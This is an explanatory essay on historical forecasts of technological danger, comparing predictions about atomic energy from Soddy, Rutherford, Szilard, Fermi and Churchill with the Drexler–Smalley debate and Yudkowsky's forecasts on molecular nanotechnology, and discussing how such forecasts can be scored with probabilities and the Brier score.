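# Forecasts of technological danger that proved too high or too low: the atomic bomb and nanotechnology

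## What a forecast of technological danger says, and how to score it

A forecast of technological danger is a claim about the harm a new technology will do. Scientists, politicians and engineers have made such forecasts about bombers, atomic energy, nuclear war and self-copying machines. Enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened, and some were far too low and others far too high.

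On 5 August 1939 Winston Churchill, then a member of Parliament without office, wrote to the British air minister that a uranium explosive might equal existing ones but was "unlikely to produce anything very much more dangerous". On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima that exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

In March 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty and later a prominent writer on the risks of AI, gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" and expected a war fought with molecular nanotechnology before 2015. A reply by den Otter (1999), *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes his message. The war did not happen, and nobody has yet built the molecule-placing machines that were supposed to make the weapons.

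### The questions inside a forecast

Each man was answering several questions at once: whether anyone could make the technology and by when, how powerful one bomb or machine would be, and whether the process could run away, so that a small start did enormous damage with no further human effort. He was also estimating how many people it would kill and whether anyone would use it.

A forecaster can be right on one of these and badly wrong on another. Churchill also told the minister that nobody would put the discovery to large-scale use for several years, which was correct. When he reprinted the letter after the war in his memoir *The Gathering Storm*, he called it remarkable "how accurate this forecast was", without mentioning that he had been wrong about the bomb's strength by a factor of thousands.

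The scorer first has to name the quantity being forecast, such as a date, the energy of an explosion or a number of deaths. A forecast overstated the danger if the danger it predicted, measured by that quantity, was greater than what happened, and understated it if the danger was smaller. A date that is too early counts as an overstatement. The exact wording also matters. Yudkowsky's 30 per cent was humanity's chance of surviving every threat together, but the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* reports it as a "70%+ chance of human extinction from nanotechnology", which is a stronger claim.

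Where the answers are numbers, they multiply, and so do the errors. Take an invented war and two invented forecasts of it:

| | What happened | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Area each one destroys | 5 km² | 10 km² | 0.5 km² |
| People per km² | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of them killed | half | all | half |
| Deaths | 200,000 | 3,200,000 | 200,000 |

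Forecaster A is off by a factor of two on every line, which most people would forgive, but the errors multiply and the total is sixteen times too high. Forecaster B gets the death toll exactly right, but thought the weapons were ten times weaker and ten times more numerous than they were. Anyone who used B's figures to plan shelters or treaties would have prepared for the wrong kind of war. A correct total is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

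A forecaster who wrongly answers "no" to whether anyone can build the weapon will put the danger at zero, however careful the rest of the forecast. When forecasters give probabilities instead, modest disagreements about each step can compound into a large disagreement about the danger. If disaster requires three steps, a forecaster who gives each an 80 per cent chance puts the chance of disaster at 51 per cent, while one who gives each 50 per cent puts it at 12.5 per cent.

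A conditional forecast is a claim about what would follow if something else happened first. Many estimates of deaths in a nuclear war are of this kind, and nobody can score them because the war has not happened. Sometimes the condition is that nobody acts on the warning. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that his projection of the future at the current rate and with "no intervention" ended with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. He planned to intervene by building a superhuman AI first, which would have made the forecast untestable. No such AI had been built by 2015, so his intervention cannot explain why the war did not happen by the date he gave.

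### Scoring a probability

Early in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about whether uranium could sustain the chain reaction that a bomb would need. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Rabi replied that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it. In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

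The result does not refute Fermi's forecast of ten per cent. Events that a good forecaster gives a ten per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, and if they never happened, the figure would be too high. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of zero or a hundred per cent.

The outcome is still evidence. If a colleague of Fermi's had said fifty per cent, the success would have been five times as probable on the colleague's figure as on Fermi's. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should then favour the colleague by five to one, though a good argument or a long reputation on Fermi's side could outweigh that.

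A large set of forecasts can be scored better than a single one. Weather forecasters had argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Glenn Brier, 1950) introduced what is now called the Brier score. In its simplest form, the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

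Squaring the error discourages forecasters from exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest, and so best, when *q* equals *p*. The rule ignores how much harm a mistake does. It penalises a missed catastrophe and a false alarm equally when the forecasts are off by the same amount, whereas Rabi's point was that a ten per cent chance is plenty to act on when the danger might kill you.

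Telling skill from luck takes many forecasts. Suppose that independent events each have a true chance of 10 per cent, and that one forecaster always says 10 per cent while another always says 20. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score about a quarter of the time over ten events, and about 4 per cent of the time over a hundred. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) examines this problem through a football forecasting tournament that the mathematics department at York runs among its members, who submit probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for every match. New weapons provide far fewer cases to score, a handful in a century compared with dozens of matches in a month at a World Cup, and those cases are hardly independent.

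Several probabilities for the same event are not separate tests of a forecaster. In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky put a 95 per cent chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance on 2007 to 2015, and the halfway point at 2012. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But all three failed for the same reason, so they count as one miss. Den Otter had told him in that 1999 reply that he tended to overestimate the dangers of nanotechnology. So far den Otter looks right, but he gave no probability, so no scoring rule can compare his remark with Yudkowsky's numbers.

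### Fission and self-copying machines

How strong one unit can be depends first on its source of energy. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Chemical reactions rearrange only the outer electrons of atoms and release a few electronvolts per molecule, or about ten for TNT. Fission splits the nucleus, the dense core of the atom, and releases about 200 million electronvolts each time, roughly twenty million times as much as a TNT molecule. A uranium nucleus weighs nearly the same as a TNT molecule, so the ratio also holds by weight, and one kilogram of uranium, completely split, releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

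None of this was a secret in 1939. Churchill had already written in *Strand* magazine that nuclear energy was at least a million times greater than molecular energy, and that only "the match to set the bonfire alight" was missing. Graham Farmelo read out the article in a lecture at Oxford.

Real bombs fall well short of the theoretical ratio because they carry casing and machinery and split only part of their fuel. Even so, Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive went from less than twice as effective as TNT in 1940 to 4,500 times as effective in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960. She attributes the jump to there being two natural sources of energy on very different scales, with nothing in between.

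The yield of a bomb is the energy of its explosion, not the damage it does, and is expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, the British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated during the war that a 10-kilogram uranium bomb with the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT would produce a blast equal to that of only 300 to 500 tons. The rest of the energy would stay behind as very hot air. He added that the shock wave would last longer than one from a chemical explosive and so do more harm to buildings.

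The missing trigger was the neutron, a particle in the nucleus that has no electric charge. Because the nucleus does not repel it, a neutron can enter a uranium nucleus and split it, which releases two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows with every round in a chain reaction. If the lump of uranium is too small, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction stops. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is called the critical mass.

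A uranium bomb needs a concentrated supply of the rare isotope uranium-235. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Neutrons of any speed split uranium-235, but only fast ones split uranium-238, which absorbs or slows too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Separating the two isotopes is slow and expensive because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

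If every split causes two more, the total number of splits after eighty doublings is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235. With fast neutrons this takes around a millionth of a second, and the last ten rounds release about 99.9 per cent of the energy. As the reaction proceeds, the metal heats up and flies apart, which lets neutrons escape and ends the reaction. If this happens ten rounds early, the bomb gives about a thousandth of the yield, so a forecaster who is slightly wrong about how long the metal holds together will greatly misjudge the size of the explosion.

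The same arithmetic lies behind the fear of nanotechnology. A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time, and it might also build copies of itself. The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* describes the dangerous version as self-replicating robots on the scale of bacteria. An assembler that makes one machine an hour will have made a hundred after a hundred hours if those machines cannot reproduce. If every machine copies itself each hour, the population doubles hourly. If the first machine weighs as much as a bacterium, the total weight passes a ton after sixty hours and a trillion tons, roughly the dry weight of everything alive, after a hundred. These figures assume that the machines never run short of material or energy, and the arithmetic does not support that assumption.

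Self-copying machines could do harm by escaping control or being used as weapons. Yudkowsky thought war with such machines far more likely, and far more deadly, than an accidental outbreak. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, reported in Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk*, participants put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons and 0.5 per cent from a nanotechnology accident. The conference report advised treating the results with scepticism.

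### Timeline, 1903 to 2026

- 1903: Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculate that radioactive atoms release many thousands of times more energy than any chemical reaction.
- 1933: Rutherford publicly dismisses the idea of drawing power from atoms. Szilard conceives of a neutron chain reaction soon afterwards.
- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin.
- 1939: On 2 August Einstein, in his *Letter from Albert Einstein to Franklin Roosevelt*, tells the president that uranium may become an important source of energy in the immediate future. Churchill sends his reassurance three days later.
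- 1940: Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculate that five kilograms of uranium-235 could explode like several thousand tons of dynamite.
- 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Attlee and Churchill (1945), in *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*, give the British account on the day of Hiroshima.
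- 1952: The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb.
- 1983: Five American scientists publish a model of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens and cools the earth.
- 1986: The engineer Eric Drexler describes molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation*.
- 1999: Yudkowsky predicts war with nanotechnology before 2015.
- 2008: The Oxford survey gives its estimates for 2100, which nobody can score yet.
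- 2026: No laboratory has announced a molecular assembler, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

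## Could atomic energy be released? Forecasts from 1903 to 1939

By 1903 physicists could measure how much energy radioactive atoms released, but nobody could speed up the release. Almost every forecaster of the next thirty-five years agreed that atoms held an enormous amount of energy, and disagreed only about whether anyone would ever be able to release it at will.

In Paris, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. In Montreal, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that a gram of radium gave out at least 15,000 calories a year (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). Burning a gram of coal yields about half that much in total, while the radium keeps giving out heat for centuries. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford and Soddy saw no reason why only radioactive elements should hold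 such energy, and supposed that every atom had it.

### Forecasts of release, from Soddy to Churchill

Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps waiting only for a suitable detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) surveys four decades of such statements and records a caveat from the lectures Soddy gave after returning to England. Each molecule that breaks down in a chemical explosive sets off its neighbours, he said, but a radium atom breaks up without affecting the atoms around it. Nobody had an idea of how to make atoms set off their neighbours until thirty years later.

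He still expected somebody to find it. During the First World War he wrote that people did "not yet" know how to release the energy at will, and that once they did, a pound of matter would equal 150 tons of dynamite. The engineer Charles Parsons told the British Association in 1919 that radium held 2.5 million times the energy of the same weight of TNT, or more than 1,100 tons of TNT per pound. The chemist William Ramsay had said in 1911 that releasing the energy would take a catalyst to speed up the very slow changes of the elements, but he did not know of one.

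By the early 1920s, hydrogen was a second possible fuel. Four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom, so combining them into helium would turn the extra mass into energy. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920 that this process keeps the stars hot. Francis Aston, who had measured the atoms' masses, estimated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

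H. G. Wells had already put atomic energy into a novel, *The World Set Free*, which came out in January 1914 with a dedication to Soddy's popular book on radium. In the story, a scientist learns in 1933 to release energy from heavy elements on demand, and a war in the 1950s destroys the great cities with what Wells called "atomic bombs". The bombs go on exploding for days, because Wells imagined accelerated radioactive decay and knew nothing of chain reactions.

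Rutherford answered Wells within months. In a lecture to the US National Academy of Sciences that April, he pointed out that radioactive decay is spontaneous and that every attempt to change its rate had failed. The kind of control Wells described, he said, "does not at present seem at all promising". In 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would find a way to release atomic energy until mankind had learned to live in peace.

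Churchill said he had read all of Wells's books twice. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", he asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might hold "the force of a thousand tons of cordite". The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, which misdates the essay to 1927, says it alludes to Wells's weapon.

Churchill's 1931 article "Fifty Years Hence" was better grounded in physics. Farmelo (2013), in *Churchill's Bomb*, shows that Churchill worked from a draft by Frederick Lindemann, professor of physics at Oxford. The article claimed that turning the hydrogen in a pound of water into helium would run a thousand-horsepower engine for a year; by modern figures, it would run for about sixteen months. Churchill had been telling the public about nuclear energy for fifteen years by August 1939, when he doubted that a uranium bomb would amount to much.

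### Rutherford's argument against particle beams

In 1919 Rutherford reported that alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive atoms emit, could knock a hydrogen nucleus out of a nitrogen atom. Nobody had deliberately broken up a nucleus before. The method hardly ever worked. According to Kragh, Rutherford's colleague Patrick Blackett later photographed the tracks of about 420,000 alpha particles and found eight such events, about one for every 50,000 particles.

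A nucleus is hard to hit because it is about ten thousand times narrower than its atom and so covers only about a hundred-millionth of the atom's area. Its positive charge also repels alpha particles and protons. A particle that misses one nucleus is unlikely to hit another, because it loses its energy to the electrons of the atoms it passes and soon stops.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, used a high voltage to fire protons at lithium. When a lithium nucleus absorbed a proton, it split into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with far more energy than the proton had carried. The newspaper *Reynolds's* announced that mankind's electrical power might multiply 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. The figure is probably the energy from one successful hit divided by the energy of the proton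 that made it, ignoring the protons that missed.

The process used more energy than it released because nearly all the protons missed. A proton accelerated through 120,000 volts carries 120,000 electronvolts, and splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million, so about one proton in 140 would have to hit for the process to break even. Press reports at the time gave several million protons for every atom split. Even if one in a million had succeeded, the experimenters would have used 120 billion electronvolts for each nucleus split, about 7,000 times the energy released. A higher voltage improves the odds of a hit, but each proton then needs more energy, and nearly all of them still stop without hitting a nucleus.

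Rutherford's argument was good, and nobody has ever got useful power by firing protons at lithium. But it assumes that the particles are charged and that each gets, in effect, one chance to react. It doesn't cover neutrons, which have no charge and so lose hardly any energy to electrons. They move through the material until a nucleus absorbs them or they escape. The argument also doesn't cover the inside of a star, where nuclei that fail to react keep their heat and collide again.

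Neutrons looked no more promising as a source of power in 1933. Physicists produced them by bombarding beryllium with alpha particles, but only about one alpha particle in ten thousand yielded a neutron, so most of the energy was wasted in making the neutrons. Rutherford knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would allow a rapid release of atomic energy, according to Science News, but he knew of no such supply.

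Lists of failed predictions usually also include the physicists Robert Millikan, who publicly dismissed the prospect of atomic energy around 1930, and Albert Einstein, who expressed doubts in 1934. Their remarks are often quoted in one-line versions without a date or place, and the wording is too loose to score as a forecast. Einstein's change of mind is better documented, in his August 1939 letter to Roosevelt.

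### What Rutherford said, and whether he meant it

Rutherford gave his famous verdict on atomic energy at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Reports of it differ in ways that affect how his forecast is scored. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the next day's account in *The Times*. *Nature* published a report signed only "A. F.", *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). Badash and colleagues quote a third, more careful version. Rutherford returned to the subject in a broadcast that autumn, which the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported in New Zealand.

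| Report | Rutherford's view, as printed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, in *Advent calendar #23* | Proton beams are "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine" | Beams for certain, other methods perhaps |
| *Atomic Transmutation* | Hopes of power from atomic transmutations are "the merest moonshine" | Every method |
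| Badash and colleagues | It is moonshine to say we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" | Every method known in 1933 |
| Hokitika Guardian | There is "little prospect" of a new source of power "by these processes" | The methods under discussion |

The words about present means and present knowledge made the statement true. Without them, it was a forecast about all atomic transmutations, which the Chicago chain reaction disproved nine years later. The wording in *The Times* can be read either way.

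The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own later denials. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin's view that they were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Jenkin argues that Rutherford was well aware that neutrons might unlock atomic energy and kept quiet for fear of another war.

Some evidence supports this, but Rutherford's doubts were older than the fears that are supposed to explain them. In 1916 he said he hoped the discovery would not come until there was peace, and in 1920 he predicted a neutral particle that would enter atoms easily, twelve years before James Chadwick found the neutron. But he had already called the prospect unpromising in 1914. He again doubted that anyone would tame the atom in 1923, as the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923) reported, when the neutron was still a conjecture and Hitler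 had yet to take power. In the Leicester talk itself, he said that experiments would prove the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research", which he is unlikely to have said if he was trying to draw attention away from it.

He said much the same in private. Badash and colleagues quote a letter, apparently from around 1919, in which he told his old friend Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration. He reasoned that if it were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours, and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights". In fact, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago, as French scientists discovered in 1972.

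None of this refutes Jenkin, since Rutherford may have believed that beams were hopeless and also worried about neutrons. But the simpler reading is that he meant what he said. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a forecast, so it does not count as an expert's mistake about physics.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, who had fled from Germany to England that year, read the report in *The Times* and was irritated by its confidence. Rincón Educativo's *Leó Szilárd conceives the idea of the nuclear chain reaction* dates his idea to the same day, 12 September, but the account relies on Szilard's recollection, and historians dispute the timing.

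His idea was to make the reaction supply its own neutrons. Suppose each neutron absorbed in a lump of some element leads, on average, to *k* further absorptions of the same kind. One neutron from outside then causes 1 + *k* + *k*² + … reactions. If *k* is less than 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), which is two reactions when *k* is a half and a hundred when *k* is 0.99. The reaction then dies out, and the experimenter has to supply another neutron. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the energy needed to produce the first neutron no longer matters.

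Szilard therefore needed an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, and nobody knew of one. In most of the reactions physicists knew, a nucleus that absorbed a neutron released a proton, an alpha particle or a gamma ray, but no neutrons.

Szilard looked for elements that behaved oddly. Indium seemed to form more kinds of radioactive atom under neutron bombardment than it should, so in 1938 he spent two weeks studying it in Rochester, New York. He found an explanation that did not involve neutrons splitting the nucleus, and gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make the process work, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* and the notes to them. That month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium splits.

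From 1934 to 1938, physicists split uranium without knowing it. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and mistook the radioactive products for new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces, but nobody followed this up. Every known reaction chipped a small fragment off a nucleus or added one to it, and uranium seemed unlikely to be different.

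The philosopher Toby Ord calls Rutherford's prediction partly self-defeating, because it provoked Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting* treats this as a reason to be less surprised by the error. The history only weakly supports the idea. Szilard's search failed, and Hahn and Strassmann were trying to identify the products of bombarded uranium, not to prove Rutherford wrong. They would probably have found fission even if Rutherford had never made the prediction. But because Szilard had been searching for years, he knew what to do with the news of fission.

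### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, while visiting the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton, and saw at once that the fragments ought to give off neutrons. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones. Uranium has about 1.6, while the stable elements about half its weight have 1.3 to 1.5, so the fragments have too many to be stable. Szilard recalled that the things Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me".

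Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi asked what he meant by that, put it at ten per cent.

*The Intellectual Migration* relies solely on Szilard for its account of the exchange. He recorded it on tape long afterwards and had argued against Fermi at the time, but he described Fermi's motive fairly. He said that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

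Fermi's ten per cent estimate depended on two steps. Fission had to release neutrons, and enough of them had to split other nuclei. Suppose he gave the first step a 40 per cent chance, and the second a 25 per cent chance if the first happened. Multiplied, these give ten per cent. Once an experiment found the neutrons, he should have raised his estimate to 25 per cent, even if none of his other views had changed.

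Szilard asked some wealthy friends for money to rent a gram of radium for the experiment, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy inventor. He and Walter Zinn did the experiment in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. They placed the radium in a block of beryllium, which gave off slow neutrons, and put uranium beside it. They detected fast neutrons, which had to come from fission because the source produced only slow ones. Fermi, who had thought of the same test independently, borrowed their source and found the neutrons too.

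The second step was harder. That spring Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. They found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them it would not, because water also absorbs neutrons, and with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Szilard gave up on water and calculated in July that graphite looked much better. Fermi's team used graphite in Chicago in 1942.

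The January estimate of ten per cent was low, but it was not foolish. Even in mid-1939, after fission had been established and the neutrons it releases had been detected, the people doing the experiments had picked a mixture that would not work.

### One route and every route

Soddy and Wells were right about the outcome without knowing how it would happen. Soddy proposed no way to trigger the release, and the method in Wells's novel, making radioactive atoms decay faster, has never produced useful power. They reasoned that the store of energy was so large that somebody would find a way to release it. The same reasoning led the physicist Oliver Lodge in 1919 to hope for clean fuel from the energy in all matter, radioactive or not. He was wrong about most of the matter people handle. Iron nuclei, for example, are among the most tightly bound, and neither splitting nor joining them releases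 energy. The size of the store was a good reason to keep looking, but people could not tell from it which elements would work, or when.

Rutherford understood proton beams deeply and was right about them, but he was wrong to extend his conclusion to atomic energy in general. Most newspaper readers never saw that he had made this leap. The cable that reached New Zealand reduced his talk to one sentence, reporting that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the "mighty energy of Nature" to be moonshine. It left out the protons and how rarely they hit anything. It also described the atom as splitting into at least 80 constituents, probably a garbled version of his remark about the eighty-odd chemical elements.

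The Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), ran the cable under the heading "A theory exploded". The Stratford Evening Post, in *Splitting the Atom* (1933), used "Scientists' hopes blasted", and the Poverty Bay Herald, in *Immediate Conversion* (1933), used "Theories disproved". For any of these headings to be true, physicists would have had to list every way to release atomic energy and prove that each one failed. Rutherford had shown that one way failed, but Szilard soon thought of another, which worked once he had the right element.

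## Could molecular machines be built, and when? Forecasts from 1986 to 2026

In 1933 nobody could point to a working nuclear chain reaction, but when the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers half a century later, he could cite living cells, in which molecular machines already build other molecules according to instructions. His critics accepted that those machines worked but disagreed with him about what else they showed to be possible.

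### Drexler's argument from living cells

Drexler first argued in a 1981 paper on protein design that people who could design proteins would go on to build machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. He set out the argument for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

Drexler's argument starts with the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids one at a time, in the order the strand specifies. Such machinery can be very accurate. Some cells copy their DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because enzymes proofread the copy. Biologists had also taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty molecules and mixed them in a test tube, where they reassembled into working ribosomes. Drexler concluded that neither heat nor quantum uncertainty prevents small clusters of atoms from working as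 programmable machines.

Drexler then argued that people could make such machines to their own designs. By 1986 genetic engineers could write DNA and get bacteria to make the matching proteins, including human insulin. But they could not predict how a new protein chain would fold, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Drexler replied that engineers only needed to find some designs that fold predictably, not to predict how every natural protein folds. He quoted William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech, who thought enzymes designed from scratch might be less than ten or fifteen years away.

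Protein machines would build tougher machines, much as human hands make steel tools. Drexler's example was an enzyme-like device that adds carbon atoms to a growing diamond fibre. The tougher machines, called assemblers, could work in a vacuum or in acid and bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", including that of another assembler.

The forecast about proteins has held up well, though designing them took longer than Rastetter hoped. In 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle made a protein with a fold unknown in nature. Drexler was right that designers would not have to wait for reliable prediction of natural folds, which came only around 2020. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of the people behind the fold predictions.

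Cells are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. They work in water and build mostly soft things, and Drexler noted that no cell makes diamond fibre. He explained that evolution proceeds by small changes and could never shut down protein machinery to replace it with something better. That may be why cells would lack diamond machines even if such machines were possible, but it does not show that the machines are possible.

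It was also unclear what an assembler could build. Drexler wrote that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, but also that they could not build everything that could exist. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who later led an attempt to develop the technology, stress this limit in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They add that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading.

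Both the promise and the danger depend on self-copying, because a single assembler would be too slow to be more than a laboratory instrument. An assembler that added a billion atoms a second would need 1.6 million years to make a gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. After thirty doublings there would be about a billion assemblers, which together could make the gram in thirteen hours.

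### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of assemblers, the Rice University chemist Richard Smalley, began as an admirer. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon whose molecules are hollow balls. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, he called himself a fan of Drexler and gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors. He also hoped to make "nanofingers" out of carbon tubes and use two of them like chopsticks to pick things up.

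By September 2001 he had changed his mind. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". He gave two reasons, in passages that Hal Finney copied to a mailing list that August. First, an atom's bonds depend on all the atoms near it, so a robot inserting one atom would also have to control every neighbour, each with its own manipulator. The reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, which has no room for that many manipulators because they are made of atoms too. A cube of diamond that size holds about 176 atoms. Second, the atom being moved would bond to the manipulators and often could not be released. He called these problems "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", phrases that had already appeared in a 1997 interview, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

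Drexler answered in an open letter. Baum (2003) later introduced it to the readers of a chemistry magazine as the first of four letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, because the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, a method he called mechanosynthesis.

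Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he argued, they needed a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. His claim about water was too strong, because the chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water, though they did not make materials such as steel.

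By then Drexler was describing a design less like a cell. In *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, he had analysed a desktop factory with computers, conveyor belts and mechanical arms, but no enzymes or free-roaming robots. The conveyors would bring molecules together only when they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or their positions, or choose something else to build. Chemists already made materials such as metals, semiconductors and diamond without water.

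Smalley's best point, made in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because all the atoms involved have to move together in the right way. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. For Drexler's plan to work, there must be enough reliable reactions to build the machine that carries them out, and only experiments could show how many there are.

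Smalley's argument about fingers was a poor reason to say that molecular machines could never be built, because it ruled out only one design, which Drexler had not proposed and which resembles Smalley's own chopsticks. Rutherford had reasoned the same way when he concluded from the failure of proton beams that atomic energy would fail. Drexler quoted Smalley's maxim about scientists, "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong," at the end of his open letter.

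Each man also had a practical reason for wanting to win the debate. Smalley, a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology funding, feared that talk of dangerous robots would turn the public against the research. Drexler thought it was dangerous to believe that assemblers were impossible, because a country that failed to develop them would in effect disarm.

### Heat, friction and errors

The physicist Richard Jones thought that Drexler's machines were probably possible but unpromising. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he wrote that he did not think they contradicted any physical law, but he objected that ordinary engineering works badly at that scale. A tiny submarine in the bloodstream would face syrupy resistance and constant battering by water molecules, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Its parts would also flex at random.

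Cells benefit from the same conditions. Random motion carries their molecules around, and sticky patches hold matching parts together when they meet. Jones therefore expected progress from soft materials and biological methods, and judged Drexler's route "the least likely to deliver results". He added that Drexler's route, unlike silicon chips, had no large body of expertise to draw on and no industry paying for progress.

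A dry factory would avoid the liquid's drag and battering, but it would still have to cope with heat. If an arm has stiffness *s*, the force per unit distance needed to push its tip aside, heat makes the tip wander by about √(*k*T/*s*), where T is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The tip of an arm a hundred times softer wanders ten times as far and can end up over the wrong atom. This is a good reason to want machines as stiff as diamond, but stiffness does not stop their surfaces from sticking.

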